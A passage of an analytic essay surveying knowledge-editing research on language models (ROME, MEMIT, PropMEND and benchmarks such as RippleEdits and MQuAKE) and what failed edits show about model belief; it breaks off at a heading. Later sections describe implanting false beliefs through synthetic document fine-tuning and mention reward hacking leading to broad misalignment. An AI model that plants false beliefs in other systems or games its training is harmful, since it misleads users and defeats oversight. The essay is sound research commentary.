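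- Logical generalization: since being a sibling works both ways, Carminowe's sibling should now be Prince.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's profession.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should now include Carminowe, because Prince founded it.
- Subject aliasing: Carminowe should also be the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name.
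- Preservation: Tyka Nelson, Prince's actual sibling, should still be his sibling.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

Preservation and relation specificity cover facts that should stay the same, and the other four criteria cover facts that should change. Which group a fact belongs to is not always obvious. Prince's mother is supposed to stay the same, but under one of the benchmark's own rules, a sibling's mother is also the person's mother. Unless Carminowe is a half-brother, either his mother or Prince's has to change.

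Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model gave the new object afterwards, and they counted a question only if the model could already state the relevant facts. For instance, if an edit gave someone a new mother, they asked about the person's new siblings only if the model could already name the mother's children. A low score is therefore unlikely to be due to a failed edit or missing knowledge.

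"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" reports tests of ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 percent. When questions used another name for the edited subject, the models scored at least 86.8 percent in every setting, but scores on the other criteria varied widely. After ROME edits, GPT-J answered 53.8 percent of the logical generalization questions correctly when the subjects came from all levels of popularity, but only 5.5 percent when the subjects were popular.

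Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit. Another possible reason is that the training text repeats the consequences of a well-known fact many times, so the model may have learned them directly and can still produce them after the fact is edited. An edit made with ROME also could hardly lead the model to name Carminowe's sibling correctly, because ROME writes only to Prince's key.

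When models edited with ROME answered related questions wrongly, the edit had usually changed their answer without correcting it. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers from each of three edited models, and only 20 to 27 percent were the model's original answer. The rest were responses like "unknown", different wrong answers or unrelated text.

### The same fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence that began "Imagine that". Averaged over the whole benchmark, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA 7B. The LLaMA results show that it helped with both halves of the problem:

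| LLaMA 7B | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization, random subjects | 54.3% | 71.1% |
| Logical generalization, popular subjects | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Relation specificity, random subjects | 38.9% | 69.6% |
| Relation specificity, popular subjects | 20.6% | 78.0% |

ROME edits sometimes worked better than putting the fact in the prompt. For recent facts, GPT-NeoX scored 54.3 percent on Compositionality I after ROME edits and 29.0 percent with the fact in the prompt. GPT-3, which Cohen and colleagues could test only with prompts, scored between 31 and 69 percent on logical generalization. In a sample of its answers to these questions, about half gave no definite answer.

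Still, in the LLaMA comparison, the model could infer many of the consequences when the new fact was in its prompt, so the poor results after editing were not simply due to an inability to infer them. After the ROME edit, the model could repeat the new fact but could not use it as well in further inferences.

### Questions that take several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, concentrated on questions that require two to four facts in a row. Each question comes from a chain in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next:

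(United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) → (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson)

The question for this chain is who is married to the British prime minister. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister, the answer should become his wife, even though no fact about her was edited. Other edits are fanciful. In one case, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and another moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, the model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville.

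For most of their tests, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-J and kept only chains whose facts it could recall one at a time. They made the edits for one question at a time, with up to four edits each, and gave credit if the model answered any of three wordings correctly:

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Every single fact in the chain recalled | Multi-step question | Multi-step question, with written reasoning |
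|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After MEMIT edits, the model could usually produce every fact in the chain, but it correctly answered only 7 percent of the questions that combined them. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods are "hard coding" new facts instead of integrating them with the rest of what the model has learned.

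Even before editing, GPT-J often failed to combine facts. It could recall every fact in every chain but answered only 40.5 percent of the questions correctly, so even a perfect edit would probably not have brought its accuracy near 100 percent. Editing removed about four-fifths of its original ability to answer these questions.

The earlier experiments on recall suggest why. If the edited fact comes first in the chain, ROME's new value appears at "United Kingdom" in the middle layers. To find Sunak's wife, the model would then have to look up facts about Sunak, but the early layers that normally retrieve them have already run. If the edited fact comes second, the prompt doesn't name its subject, so the model may never produce the key that ROME edited. Written reasoning avoids both problems because the model can first write "Rishi Sunak" and then process his name from the first layer. This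 fits ROME's rise from 7.4 to 19.9 percent, though that was still only half the unedited model's score.

Results were more mixed for edits that reflected real changes in the world. Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J to match changes in Wikidata between 2021 and 2023, mostly in who held an office. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the one edited with MEND answered 38.2 percent of the multi-step questions correctly, not far below the unedited model's 46.8 percent on the old facts. The models edited with ROME and MEMIT answered only 11.3 percent and 4.8 percent correctly.

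Zhong and colleagues also built a system called MeLLo that keeps the edits as a list of sentences outside the model. The model breaks a question into smaller ones and gives a provisional answer to each. A search program then finds the most similar sentence in the list, and the model revises its answer if that sentence contradicts it. With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9 percent of the questions when the list held only the edits for the current question, and 14.2 percent when it held the edits for 3,000 questions. With MEMIT and written reasoning, the figures were 11.8 and 5.4 percent.

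MeLLo resembles the kind of program McCarthy proposed, in which a general procedure looks up separately stored sentences. Some of MeLLo's advantage comes from explicitly splitting the question into parts, and it depends on the search program finding the right sentence. But it shows that a model may make more use of a new fact when it reads the fact in a sentence than when one of its layers is edited to contain it.

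### Checking an edited model against a Bayesian reasoner

RippleEdits and MQuAKE test consequences that are supposed to follow with certainty, but many consequences of a new fact are only probable. Someone who learns that a woman studied at a school of architecture should think it more likely that she is an architect, without being sure. Testing a model on such cases requires knowing how much the probability of each answer should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, created an artificial world in which they could calculate this.

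Hase and colleagues took about 100,000 facts from Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Some facts in this dataset make others more likely. For example, a person's place of education affects their occupation, and their birthplace affects their citizenship. The researchers trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on these sentences alone, so they knew exactly what evidence it had received. It memorized over 90 percent of the facts.

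The standard of comparison was a Bayesian reasoner, a program that updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. It works by counting sentences, and it adds one to the count for every possible object so that none has a probability of zero:

P(object) = (1 + number of sentences with this object) / (sum of the same quantity over all objects)

For an occupation, the reasoner considers each place where the person might have studied:

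P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose there are only two schools, and eight sentences place Arthur Green at the art school and none at the law school. The reasoner gives the art school a probability of 9/10. If 10 percent of the art school's students and 80 percent of the law school's become lawyers, the probability that he is a lawyer is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.17. The reasoner treats an edit that places him at the law school as 1,000 new sentences placing him there. The probability of the law school rises to 1,001/1,010, and the probability that he is a lawyer to about 0.79.

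Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by training a rank-one addition to the second matrix of its MLP layers, a method that performs about as well as ROME. The following results are for edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation. They show how often the transformer's answer matched the reasoner's:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
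|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation, for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation, for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits worked on the edited sentences and hardly affected other subjects, but they almost never correctly changed answers that depended on the edited fact. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The reasoner's most probable occupation for her then became politician instead of Hollywood producer, but the transformer's answer did not change to match.

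The 1 percent may not be a good measure of how well language models reason in general. The training text stated people's occupations as well as their schools, so the transformer could memorize both without learning to infer one from the other. The reasoner estimates a person's occupation only from their school and ignores sentences that state the occupation directly. That is correct in the artificial world because the researchers designed it that way. In the real world, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer would not normally change their mind on learning that she had gone to a different school.

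Another part of the experiment used sentences with "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false". After an edit, the transformer gave a high probability to the new sentence but did not treat the same sentence followed by "is true" as correct. We can learn little about editing from this failure, because the transformer's probabilities for such sentences were already incoherent before the edit. It had memorized many sentences with these words but apparently had not learned what the words meant. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better on both parts.

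### Facts that change when they should not

ROME appeared to cause little unwanted change when tested on CounterFact, but much more when tested on the relation specificity questions in RippleEdits. These questions cover other facts about the edited subject, and Cohen and colleagues used only those that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Afterwards, GPT-2 XL answered only 37.6 percent of them correctly with ROME, 39.1 percent with MEMIT and 34.4 percent with MEND.

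This is what we would expect if ROME replaces everything that a layer contributes about a subject, and it is the clearest evidence so far that such edits change more than one fact. Part of the loss may have a simpler cause, since any prominent new fact seems to interfere with the model's other answers to some extent. When the new fact was in the prompt and the weights were unchanged, LLaMA also failed on 22 percent of these questions for popular subjects and 30 percent for random ones. But the losses after ROME edits were 79 and 61 percent, so this interference explains only a minority of them.

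The model also gets more facts about other subjects wrong as edits accumulate. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, then asked about neighbouring facts that the model had originally known. It still answered 28.2 percent correctly after MEMIT edits and 31.0 percent after AlphaEdit edits. Suresh and Hariharan found a much higher neighbourhood score for AlphaEdit, but their test only required the model to prefer the true answer to one false answer, while *SUIT* required it to produce the true answer.

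Park and colleagues attribute much of the damage to what different subjects' keys have in common. Suppose the Space Needle has the key (3, 1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower has the key (3, 0, 1). The 3 might stand for something general, such as being a proper name, while the other two numbers distinguish the towers. Without correction, an edit affects another key in proportion to its dot product with the edited key. That product is 10 for the Space Needle and 9 for the Eiffel Tower, so the edit would affect both almost equally. If the experimenter removes the 3 and uses (0, 1, 0) for the edit, the dot product for the Eiffel Tower is zero.

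MEMIT and AlphaEdit correct for overlap between subjects' keys, but they evidently leave much of it. Park and colleagues propose SUIT, which estimates the common part from the keys of 10,000 subjects and subtracts it before making the edit. In prompts about neighbouring subjects, this common part accounted for 68 percent of MEMIT's effect on the first edited layer, 81 percent of AlphaEdit's and 2 percent of SUIT's.

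SUIT also restricts the new value to two directions, one that mainly raises the new answer's probability and one that mainly lowers the old answer's. In a standard edit, only about a quarter of the change (measured by squared length) lies in these two directions, but that quarter raised the new answer's probability more than the rest did, so much of the change is not needed for the new fact. With both restrictions, Llama 3 kept 74.2 percent of the neighbouring answers and produced 99.7 percent of the new ones.

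Some of the damage that earlier studies found therefore came from crude editing, and more careful editing can separate facts that crude editing disturbs together. This supports the localist view. But the neighbouring facts in this test are about other subjects, so the test does not show that SUIT can change one fact about a tower without changing other facts about the same tower.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* studies a transformer trained from scratch on an artificial network of related entities, whose structure allowed the model to infer some facts it had not seen. Editing a single fact distorted the model's representations of other entities, including ones the edit did not concern, and the model got worse both at recalling facts and at inferring new ones. The paper calls this distortion "representation shattering" and also reports signs of it in pretrained Llama and Mamba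 models.

A model might represent cities by vectors that roughly preserve which cities are near each other, as a map does. This could help it work out distances that never appeared in its training text. An edit that moves one city far away by changing weights that all the cities share could distort the whole arrangement. The model would then lose both individual facts about distances and the arrangement that let it work out others. The facts in such a model would not be like separate entries in a list, even if an experimenter could sometimes change one without changing the others.

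### More recent scores

Newer editing methods have not solved either half of the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods. For each edit, they assembled a set of facts that should change and a set that should stay, and measured

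desired propagation = facts with the correct new answer / all facts that should change

unwanted change = facts that lost their right answer / all facts that should stay

Across the five methods, desired propagation averaged 62.5 percent and unwanted change averaged 64.7 percent. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, caused the most unwanted change, at 71.2 percent. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, did best on both measures, with 68.2 percent propagation and 54.5 percent unwanted change.

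The figure for unwanted change is, if anything, too low, because its denominator includes facts that the model already got wrong before the edit, and the edit could not turn those from right to wrong. The figure for propagation could be too high, because it counts any fact with the correct new answer, even if the model already gave that answer before the edit.

Huang and colleagues also looked for features that predicted these changes. Facts that should have stayed the same were more likely to change if their keys were close to the edited key or to one another. Facts that should have changed were more likely to do so when their keys were moderately close to the edited key, but less likely when the keys were very close. Most methods also propagated edits better between facts with similar gradients, meaning that training on either fact would change the weights in a similar way. *Why Does New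 Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) had proposed gradient similarity as a predictor of propagation. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise suggests that unwanted effects arise mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations.

These patterns are only correlations, but they suggest that an edit can spread between two facts because the model represents them with similar keys or gradients, whether or not one fact follows from the other. The similarity that helps change the model's answer about the Space Needle's country to France could also change its answer about the architect. A correct new answer to one related question is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred it, particularly if the edit also changed unrelated answers.

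### Why the scores are hard to compare

Higher percentages in newer papers don't show that propagation has improved since 2023. Cohen and colleagues reported 5.5 percent on logical generalization when ROME edited facts about popular subjects in GPT-J. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues report 52.6 percent for the same model, method, group of subjects and criterion. The figure is probably higher mainly because Huang and colleagues generated related facts for each edit and had every method write those into the model along with the original edit.

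The two studies also differ in which cases they count. Cohen and colleagues made one edit at a time and left out failed edits and facts the model had not known. Huang and colleagues made hundreds of edits in batches of ten and counted all of them. When Park and Jo ran 100 RippleEdits cases on several models and methods, between 18 and 99 passed the initial check, depending on the condition. They warn against comparing the scores directly, because each score covers a different set of edits. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could look better than one that also succeeds on hard ones.

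A model can answer some test questions by copying from the edited sentence. In the part of RippleEdits that *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) used for testing, that sentence contained the answer to 31.9 percent of the questions. Simply training a model further on the sentence raised its accuracy on these questions from 11.6 to 76.0 percent, but accuracy fell from 9.2 to 7.8 percent on questions about consequences that the sentence did not state. An average over all the questions would therefore make the edit seem to have propagated well.

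### Supplying the consequences

One way to improve propagation is to work out the consequences of an edit beforehand and edit them too. ChainEdit, which Dong, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with logical rules. If an edit changes someone's mother, a rule can derive who the person's new siblings are, and ChainEdit writes those facts into the weights along with the new mother. The edited model may then answer a question about the siblings without inferring who they are, because the edit already included those facts.

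Huang and colleagues' Joint Neighborhood Optimization follows the same approach but is designed to keep the edits from conflicting. It computes the new values for the edited fact and its consequences together, and penalizes large differences between the values for facts with similar keys. It also limits changes that are likely to affect facts that should stay the same, and does not apply an edit if the planned values do not make the new answers likely enough. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1 percent on logical generalization and 72.4 percent on relation specificity. The best scores among the other methods were 63.1 and 58.7 percent.

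One of those other methods combined AlphaEdit with ChainEdit and scored 62.7 percent on logical generalization, compared with 60.5 percent for AlphaEdit alone. This comparison understates what ChainEdit adds, because plain AlphaEdit also received the related facts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of related facts can ensure that an edit reaches every consequence. They suggest withholding some of the facts that should change and using them to test how well a method generalizes. Without such a test, a high score may only show that a model can accept several related edits at once.

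### Training an editor on consequences

PropMEND gives the model no list of consequences when it makes an edit. Like MEND, it uses a second network to modify the weight changes that ordinary training on a new sentence would make. MEND's developers trained this network so that the edited model would answer rewordings of the new fact. Liu and colleagues instead trained it on questions about consequences. If q₁ to q_P are the questions for one edit and a₁ to a_P are their answers, the second network learns to reduce

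−(1/P) × [log P(a₁ | q₁) + … + log P(a_P | q_P)]

where the probabilities come from the edited model. A further term penalizes changes to the model's answers on unrelated questions. After this training, the second network receives only the new sentence, such as one stating that Keir Starmer is prime minister, and has to change the weights so that the model can also answer which party the prime minister belongs to.

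Liu and colleagues tested PropMEND on Llama 3.2 1B, using RippleEdits cases that they had not used in training. They did not leave out failed edits or unknown facts:

| Llama 3.2 1B | Consequences stated in the new sentence | Other consequences | Facts that should stay and are not in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
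| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

PropMEND did as well as putting the fact in the prompt, and much better than MEMIT or MEND, on questions about consequences that the sentence did not state. Its accuracy of 22.4 percent is still low, but many of the questions were about people and places too obscure for such a small model to have learned much about. Part of the improvement may not be due to propagation, since accuracy on facts that the edit should not change also rose, from 27.7 to 35.4 percent. The second network had trained on thousands of similar edits, and its updates may have made the model better at such questions in general.

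Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of obscure facts by writing a new test with invented people and well-known places. In one passage, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, lived in South Korea and died in China. The model then has to name the currency of the country where he was born. The answer isn't in the passage, and the model can't have learned anything about Jacobson in its original training.

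PropMEND answered 64.0 percent of these questions when the second network had already trained on the same kinds of relation and the same real places. This is better evidence of inference than ChainEdit's results, because nobody had told the model how Jacobson was connected to the dollar. But the second network might also have learned to prepare the weights for particular follow-up questions, such as ones about a country's currency. In the hardest test, with unfamiliar relations and places, accuracy fell to 17.7 percent. PropMEND still did better than the other editing methods, but a general ability to draw consequences from new facts should have transferred much better.

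## What do failed consequences show about belief?

After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, a model may still answer that the tower is in the United States. The model could have separate beliefs about the tower's city and country, because propositional modularity allows one belief to change while the others stay the same. Henry, for example, can learn where his keys are and go on searching the bedroom. The answer about the country does count against the new fact having the inferential role of a belief, because it does not reflect an obvious consequence of that fact.

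Only unwanted changes, such as a new architect for the tower, count against discreteness. Current editing methods often cause both unwanted changes and failed consequences in the same model, but either could occur alone. For example, a word processor keeps its sentences separate but draws no conclusions from them, while a model that rearranged everything it had stored about the tower after each edit might still reason well from the result.

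ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* contrasts human beliefs, which can be modular and inconsistent, with neural networks, which it describes as more globally connected. Such connections would explain the unwanted changes, but not why the country stays the same when the city is edited, since one would expect both to change in a thoroughly connected network.

### From failed consequences to no beliefs

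Anyone who argues from failed consequences to the conclusion that a model has no beliefs needs at least these steps:

1. A believer draws the obvious consequences of what it believes.
2. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris often fails to draw obvious consequences, such as that the tower is in France.
3. Therefore the edited model does not believe that the tower is in Paris.
4. The edit created the same kind of state that training creates when a model learns a fact.
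5. Therefore the unedited model did not believe that the tower was in Seattle.

The results from RippleEdits and MQuAKE are good evidence for the second step, but the argument is easier to challenge in two other places. Someone who thinks models have beliefs can deny that an edit creates the same kind of state as training does. They can also deny that a believer draws every obvious consequence, since people miss some too.

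### What should follow from an edit?

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues argue that it is often unclear how an edited model should answer. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and philosophers have not agreed on how to decide which possibility is closest to the actual world. Simple edits raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he might live in many other places.

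Seattle built the Space Needle for its world's fair in 1962. If the tower is in Paris, perhaps Paris held that fair or someone moved the tower afterwards. Both are consistent with the edit, so a model that still connects the tower with a fair in Seattle has not clearly made a mistake. The edit also does not specify which Paris, and a tower in Paris, Texas, would still be in the United States.

An edit usually consists only of a prompt and a new answer. A person who learned the same thing would also know who told them, in what setting and perhaps with what evidence, and could use this to decide how far to trust it. Hase and colleagues add that two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same information if their other beliefs differ. They knew of no earlier editing study that had taken a model's other beliefs into account.

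These problems make some scores unreliable, but failures on the simplest questions still count as failures. For example, once Rishi Sunak is prime minister, his wife is the prime minister's wife, whatever else has changed.

A more serious objection is to the editing methods. Hase and colleagues point out that nothing in a model's training clearly teaches it to revise its beliefs. The model learns to predict a fixed body of text, and later to satisfy raters whose judgements are also fixed. Neither task requires it to take in a new fact and adjust its existing beliefs. A typical edit changes the weights until one answer becomes more likely, which is closer to further training in word prediction than to revising a belief. If a model can have coherent beliefs, some setting of its weights should combine the new fact with everything that follows from it, but there is no particular reason to expect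 a typical edit to produce that setting.

PropMEND's results support this diagnosis, since an editor trained on consequences could spread some changes that MEMIT could not. Hase and colleagues also cite a finding that models in further training sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative, which is some evidence of a learned ability that better methods might use.

However, they name two other possible causes of failure. The model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be simulating the people who wrote its training text instead of aiming at the truth. An edited model's answers do not show which cause is responsible. Facts that a model learned in training are more informative, because if the model fails to use them, an edit cannot be the cause.

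### Combining facts learned in training

To complete the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model could recall that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and then that his mother was called Lula. Or it could have learned the answer to the whole question separately, in which case changing the singer it associates with the song would not change its answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for signs of the two-step process in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 such prompts.

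To see whether a model had identified Wonder, they took its vector at the end of the song's title, converted it into vocabulary scores, and measured the probability of the first token of his name. Substitutions like changing "Thriller" to "Superstition" raised the probability of the corresponding name in about 70 percent of cases. When they altered the activations to make that name still more likely, the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave for prompts like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60 percent of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

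The average combines kinds of question with very different results. For up to 23 percent of the 52 kinds, both effects occurred in more than 80 percent of prompts. Larger models were better at identifying the unnamed person, but no better at using that information to find the answer.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined cases in which a model could state two facts separately but failed to combine them. In such a case, a model could name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse, but did not complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They tested six Llama and Pythia models, after removing prompts that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as those it still answered correctly without the song's title.

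The researchers copied the vector at "Imagine" into a different prompt that led the model to describe whatever the vector stood for. In 41 to 78 percent of the cases where the model had failed the combined question, it still described Lennon. The information about Lennon usually appeared in early layers, and the answer to the whole question in later ones. Most of the models identified Lennon later when they failed than when they succeeded. In Llama 3 8B, his name first became readable at layer 9 on average when the model succeeded, and at layer 12 when it failed.

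Biran and colleagues suspected that by the time these models had identified Lennon, they had passed the layers that could look up his wife. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue. This gave the right answer in 32 to 66 percent of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position. These percentages are optimistic, because a case counted if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs. Still, many of the failures seem to come from the order in which the model did its work, and not from a missing fact. (*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models really take the two steps in this order.)

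With real facts, it is hard to rule out that the training text contained the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans therefore fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024). For example, a model might learn from separate question-and-answer pairs that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these two-fact chains, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to answer such questions. The training left out the combined question for another 243 chains.

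On those 243 chains, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did no better than chance when they had to answer the combined question immediately, but usually answered correctly when they could write out the steps first. Llama 3 8B also beat chance without writing out the steps if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt.

Balesni and colleagues tried to correct the order of the two steps by training the first set of facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second set into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy stayed near chance, so reaching the second fact too late can't be the whole explanation. They suggested that the model represents Hay differently when her name is an answer than when it is the subject of a question. Wang and Sun suggested something similar about Tom Cruise to explain the reversal curse.

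The results were better when one of the two facts was real. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20 percent of such questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64 percent if it had combined every pair it recalled.

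A model may fail to combine facts even when it learned all of them in its original training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a closest friend and an enemy. The smallest model correctly answered 97 percent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 percent of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's friend was born.

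Adding sentences that combined facts about some of these people raised the score for those people to as much as 76 percent on questions left out of the later question-answering training, though some of the added sentences may have stated the answers. The score for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 percent. Karmim and colleagues infer that the models learned associations specific to each person instead of a general way of combining facts. Their largest model had 774 million parameters, and the study covered only friends and enemies.

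A model can also lose the ability to combine facts without losing the facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed a transformer that handles two-step questions by passing the result of the first step back through its layers for the second. When they trained it to predict every word of its text, as developers train language models, its accuracy on new two-step questions rose and then declined. It could recall both facts throughout the decline.

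In these experiments, models fail to use facts that nobody has edited, so poor editing is not the only cause of failed consequences. But the failures are only weak evidence that the facts are missing or defective. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, linked other people to them by saying who was born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of the linked people. No model reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. The prompt contained all the facts, so the models' difficulty was in combining them.

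### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

If the edit causes the failed consequences, teaching the model the same false fact another way should give better results. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of teaching a model false facts. The most successful was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as true, and researchers then train the target model on them.

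Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer declining to switch tours, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they edited the model with AlphaEdit and gave an unaltered model the most convincing of 20 persuasive prompts.

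One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, instead of 350. To test whether the model used this fact when not asked about it directly, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out faster, so the false fact should raise the estimate. Models trained on the documents usually answered in line with the implanted fact, as did models that had it in the prompt, although both did worse with absurd facts. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not, and they often produced one aspect of a false fact without the rest.

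When Slocum and colleagues told the models to answer according to what they really believed, or had another model argue against the false fact, models given the persuasive prompt often stopped affirming it. Models trained on the documents mostly continued to affirm it, unless it was absurd.

This is the best evidence that consequences can fail after an edit because of the edit itself. Llama could use a new false fact in many tasks after training on documents about it, but not after AlphaEdit edits. The comparison is not quite fair, however. Slocum and colleagues based the documents on a description several paragraphs long that included some implications of the false fact. Some of the 40,000 documents about hot ovens may well have mentioned maintenance costs, in which case the model could have learned this consequence without inferring it. Slocum and colleagues also found that the variety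 of the documents greatly helped the fact generalize. AlphaEdit received sentences from the same description, which is more than a single fact but far less text than 40,000 documents.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. After the model was trained on synthetic documents, these probes usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for any single direction in its activations that separated the false statements from the true ones, and tested each probe on a fact it had not been trained on. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution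 that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, since the synthetic documents have their own style, including more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

Later studies found limits to the method. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a training task to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The trained models described reward hacking favourably, but when they were further trained to do it, they became misaligned much more broadly, as models often do after such training. Telling models during the further training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the broader misalignment. The documents had changed what the models wrote about reward hacking without changing how they generalized from it. Jose and Stastny found that training on documents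 had predictable effects when it added new associations, but unpredictable effects when it had to override old ones. Their case concerns an attitude towards a kind of behaviour, so the result may not apply to factual associations such as those about towers.

Training on the documents can also change more than the intended fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, report that models trained this way became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. So the method that does best on inferential role does not clearly pass the discreteness test.

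Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid training a new model for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag at the start of each prompt. They then put new facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without naming the prompt as its source. The original model did so in 9 percent of responses, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. If such responses express beliefs, a model can have a belief that is not in its weights, which would support the view that belief does not depend on how a model stores facts. But the measure counts any mention of the source as a failure, and a person can believe something and still say where they read it. The trained model also gave up the facts more easily under push-back than models trained on documents about a single fact.

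### When the model reasons in writing

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to detect a conflict between a new fact and the rest of what they have learned. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B by implanting six false facts through documents, then having it reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model's reasoning included the fact that 350 degrees was common advice for cakes, but it still gave 450. It rarely reversed a position from early in its reasoning.

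Facts edited into the weights seem to be less secure. *CRANE* (2026) reports that existing editing methods fail in three ways on models that accept images and reason in writing, and that the usual tests miss these failures because they do not examine the reasoning. Putting the new fact in the prompt does not always help. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that a new fact introduced partway through a model's reasoning can interrupt it or send it in another direction.

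A model may also reason its way back to the old fact. *ThinkEval* (2025) tests whether a series of questions can recover what an edit was supposed to remove, for example by deducing Hogwarts from Slytherin, one of the school's houses. Similarly, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might write that the tower dates from the Seattle world's fair and conclude that it must be in Seattle. The edit would have failed, but that would not show that the model lacked beliefs. A person briefly persuaded that the tower was in Paris might sensibly change their mind for the same reason.

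### How many consequences can a believer miss?

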